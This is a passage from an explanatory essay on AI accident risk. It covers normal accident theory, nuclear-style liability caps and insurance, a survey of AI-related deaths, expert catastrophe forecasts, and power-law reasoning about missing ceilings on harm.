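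The argument is about how often accidents happen, so it doesn't depend on a ceiling on their severity. Neither does the advice to loosen coupling, for example by asking a passenger to confirm an action before a language model can steer or brake a car. But some of the essay's premises look weaker now. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues expected no fatal risks from AI any time soon, although they mention a man in India who starved after an automated system denied him food rations. They also thought few systems linked AI models together, but about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages during the July 2026 incident.

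*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* discusses Perrow's division between technologies that people should abandon and those they should redesign. That choice depends partly on how bad an accident could be, so the paper treats potential harm as a separate ingredient of a normal accident.

Researchers also disagree about which disasters the theory covers. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow described. But according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow himself contrasted Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger with normal accidents and concluded that the three disasters involved serious management failures. If so, better management might prevent many AI accidents too. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work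 as a "high-reliability organization", one that runs dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Bianchi and colleagues doubt that the rapidly growing number of groups using AI can all meet that standard.

The theory is safer to use as a list of things to check than as a forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the similar point that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI system has to explain how that system's parts interact.

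### Nuclear-style liability

A law modeled on nuclear liability law can set a maximum payment for AI accidents even when nobody knows the maximum harm. Proposals for such a law may seem to require a known limit on harm, because insurers want one. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, include a bounded maximum loss among their six criteria for an insurable risk. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that private insurance works best when the potential harm is bounded in scope and duration.

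The United States did this for reactors in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current scheme, as Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident's cost, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for costs beyond that.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for AI catastrophes. Only the developers of the most capable models would be liable, even if they had not been careless. The law would cap their liability and require them to carry insurance. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising the cap far above, say, $200 billion would probably make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. A bankrupt company can't pay more than it owns, so victims may get more from a high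 cap with compulsory insurance than from unlimited liability.

To see what the cap does, suppose AI losses of at least $1 million follow a power law with α = 0.7, and the law limits the insurer's payment to $1 billion per accident:

| Largest possible loss | Average loss | Average payment by the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $16 million | $16 million |
| $100 trillion | $584 million | $24 million |

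The insurer's average payment rises by only about half when the ceiling rises 100,000-fold, so an insurer that knows how heavy the tail is could set a premium without knowing the ceiling. But in the second row, the government or the victims bear 96 percent of the average loss. The case for compulsory insurance therefore doesn't depend on a ceiling on harm, but without one there is no basis for assuring the public that its share of the loss will be small.

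Kierans and colleagues accept that the Price-Anderson cap limits liability and not harm, but they still regard nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine. Critics had objected that nuclear weapons have physical constraints that AI lacks. Kierans and colleagues reply that they are comparing AI with power stations. This answers only part of the objection, because power stations also have physical constraints, including a known inventory.

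The American scheme made some use of that inventory. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) explains that the government charged plants for its protection in proportion to their maximum power. This gave operators no reason to take more care once they had built the plant. Trout would base an AI fee on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and on a survey that pays experts for honest estimates of the risk. Effective compute is a worse guide to harm than a reactor's power, so the fee would be no more accurate than the survey.

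Tran raises the political objection that government support could leave AI companies with the profits and the public with the losses, and that the public benefit is less clear than it was for vaccines.

### Deaths so far and expert forecasts

For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public incident databases in spring 2025 for fatal and near-fatal cases, using words such as "fatal", "kill" and "suicide". More than 50 of the cases involved robots, including well over 30 with self-driving vehicles and about 15 with military systems. The smaller categories were essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents. These include deaths after people followed navigation directions, and two suicides that people suspected a chatbot had encouraged.

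These counts are rough. Many of the robots had no AI, and in many Tesla crashes it is unclear whether Autopilot was on. Tuovinen sorted the cases alone and calls the findings tentative. The survey counts incidents but not the deaths in each, so it can't be used to estimate α or a ceiling.

Experts expect much worse. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in 37 countries about the five years to late 2030. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. They did this in three rounds between September and November 2025, and saw the group's answers and reasons before the second and third. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy.

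| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards (95% interval) | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

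The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if no new safeguards are added. The list includes deliberate attacks and gradual social change as well as accidents, and a catastrophe can be a $100 billion loss with no deaths. The experts were specialists in AI risk without a track record in forecasting, and some had volunteered, so the sample may lean towards people who are worried. They disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. The top severity level has no upper limit, so the survey gives neither a maximum nor an average severity.

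Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments, which gave chances of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. At least one tournament counted only disasters that killed 800 million people, not one million. If α is 0.7, the larger disaster is about 108 times rarer, which would reduce their 21.5 percent to roughly 0.2 percent, within the tournaments' range. If α is 1.5, it would fall to 0.001 percent. So the experts and the forecasters may disagree less than they seem to, but only if the tail is heavy and the experts mostly had deaths in mind, which is doubtful.

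### Low death tolls and missing ceilings

AI accidents have killed few people at a time, but this is not good evidence of a low ceiling, because we should expect small tolls so far with or without one. Suppose there have been 50 fatal accidents, with death tolls drawn from a power law that starts at one death, with α = 0.7 and no ceiling. We would expect 0.4 of them to have killed more than 1,000 people, and there would be a 67 percent chance that none did.

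The record is evidence against an extremely heavy tail. If α were 0.3, we would expect about six of the 50 accidents to have killed more than 1,000 people. But this evidence applies only to systems like those in the record. A single self-driving car can hit only the people near it, so even from thousands of crashes we would learn little about how much harm an agent with access to hospitals and power grids could cause.

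The risk of a disaster also depends on how often accidents happen and how steeply their frequency falls with size (α), so a missing ceiling doesn't prove that the risk is high. For example, two hypothetical AI systems could each have accidents that kill up to a billion people. The first has an accident with at least 10 deaths once a decade, with α = 1.5, while the second has ten such accidents a year, with α = 0.7. We would expect an accident that kills more than 10,000 people about once in 316,000 years with the first system and about once in 13 years with the second, which makes it about 25,000 times as likely with the second. The second system's operator could make such disasters ten times rarer by preventing nine accidents in ten, even without lowering the ceiling.
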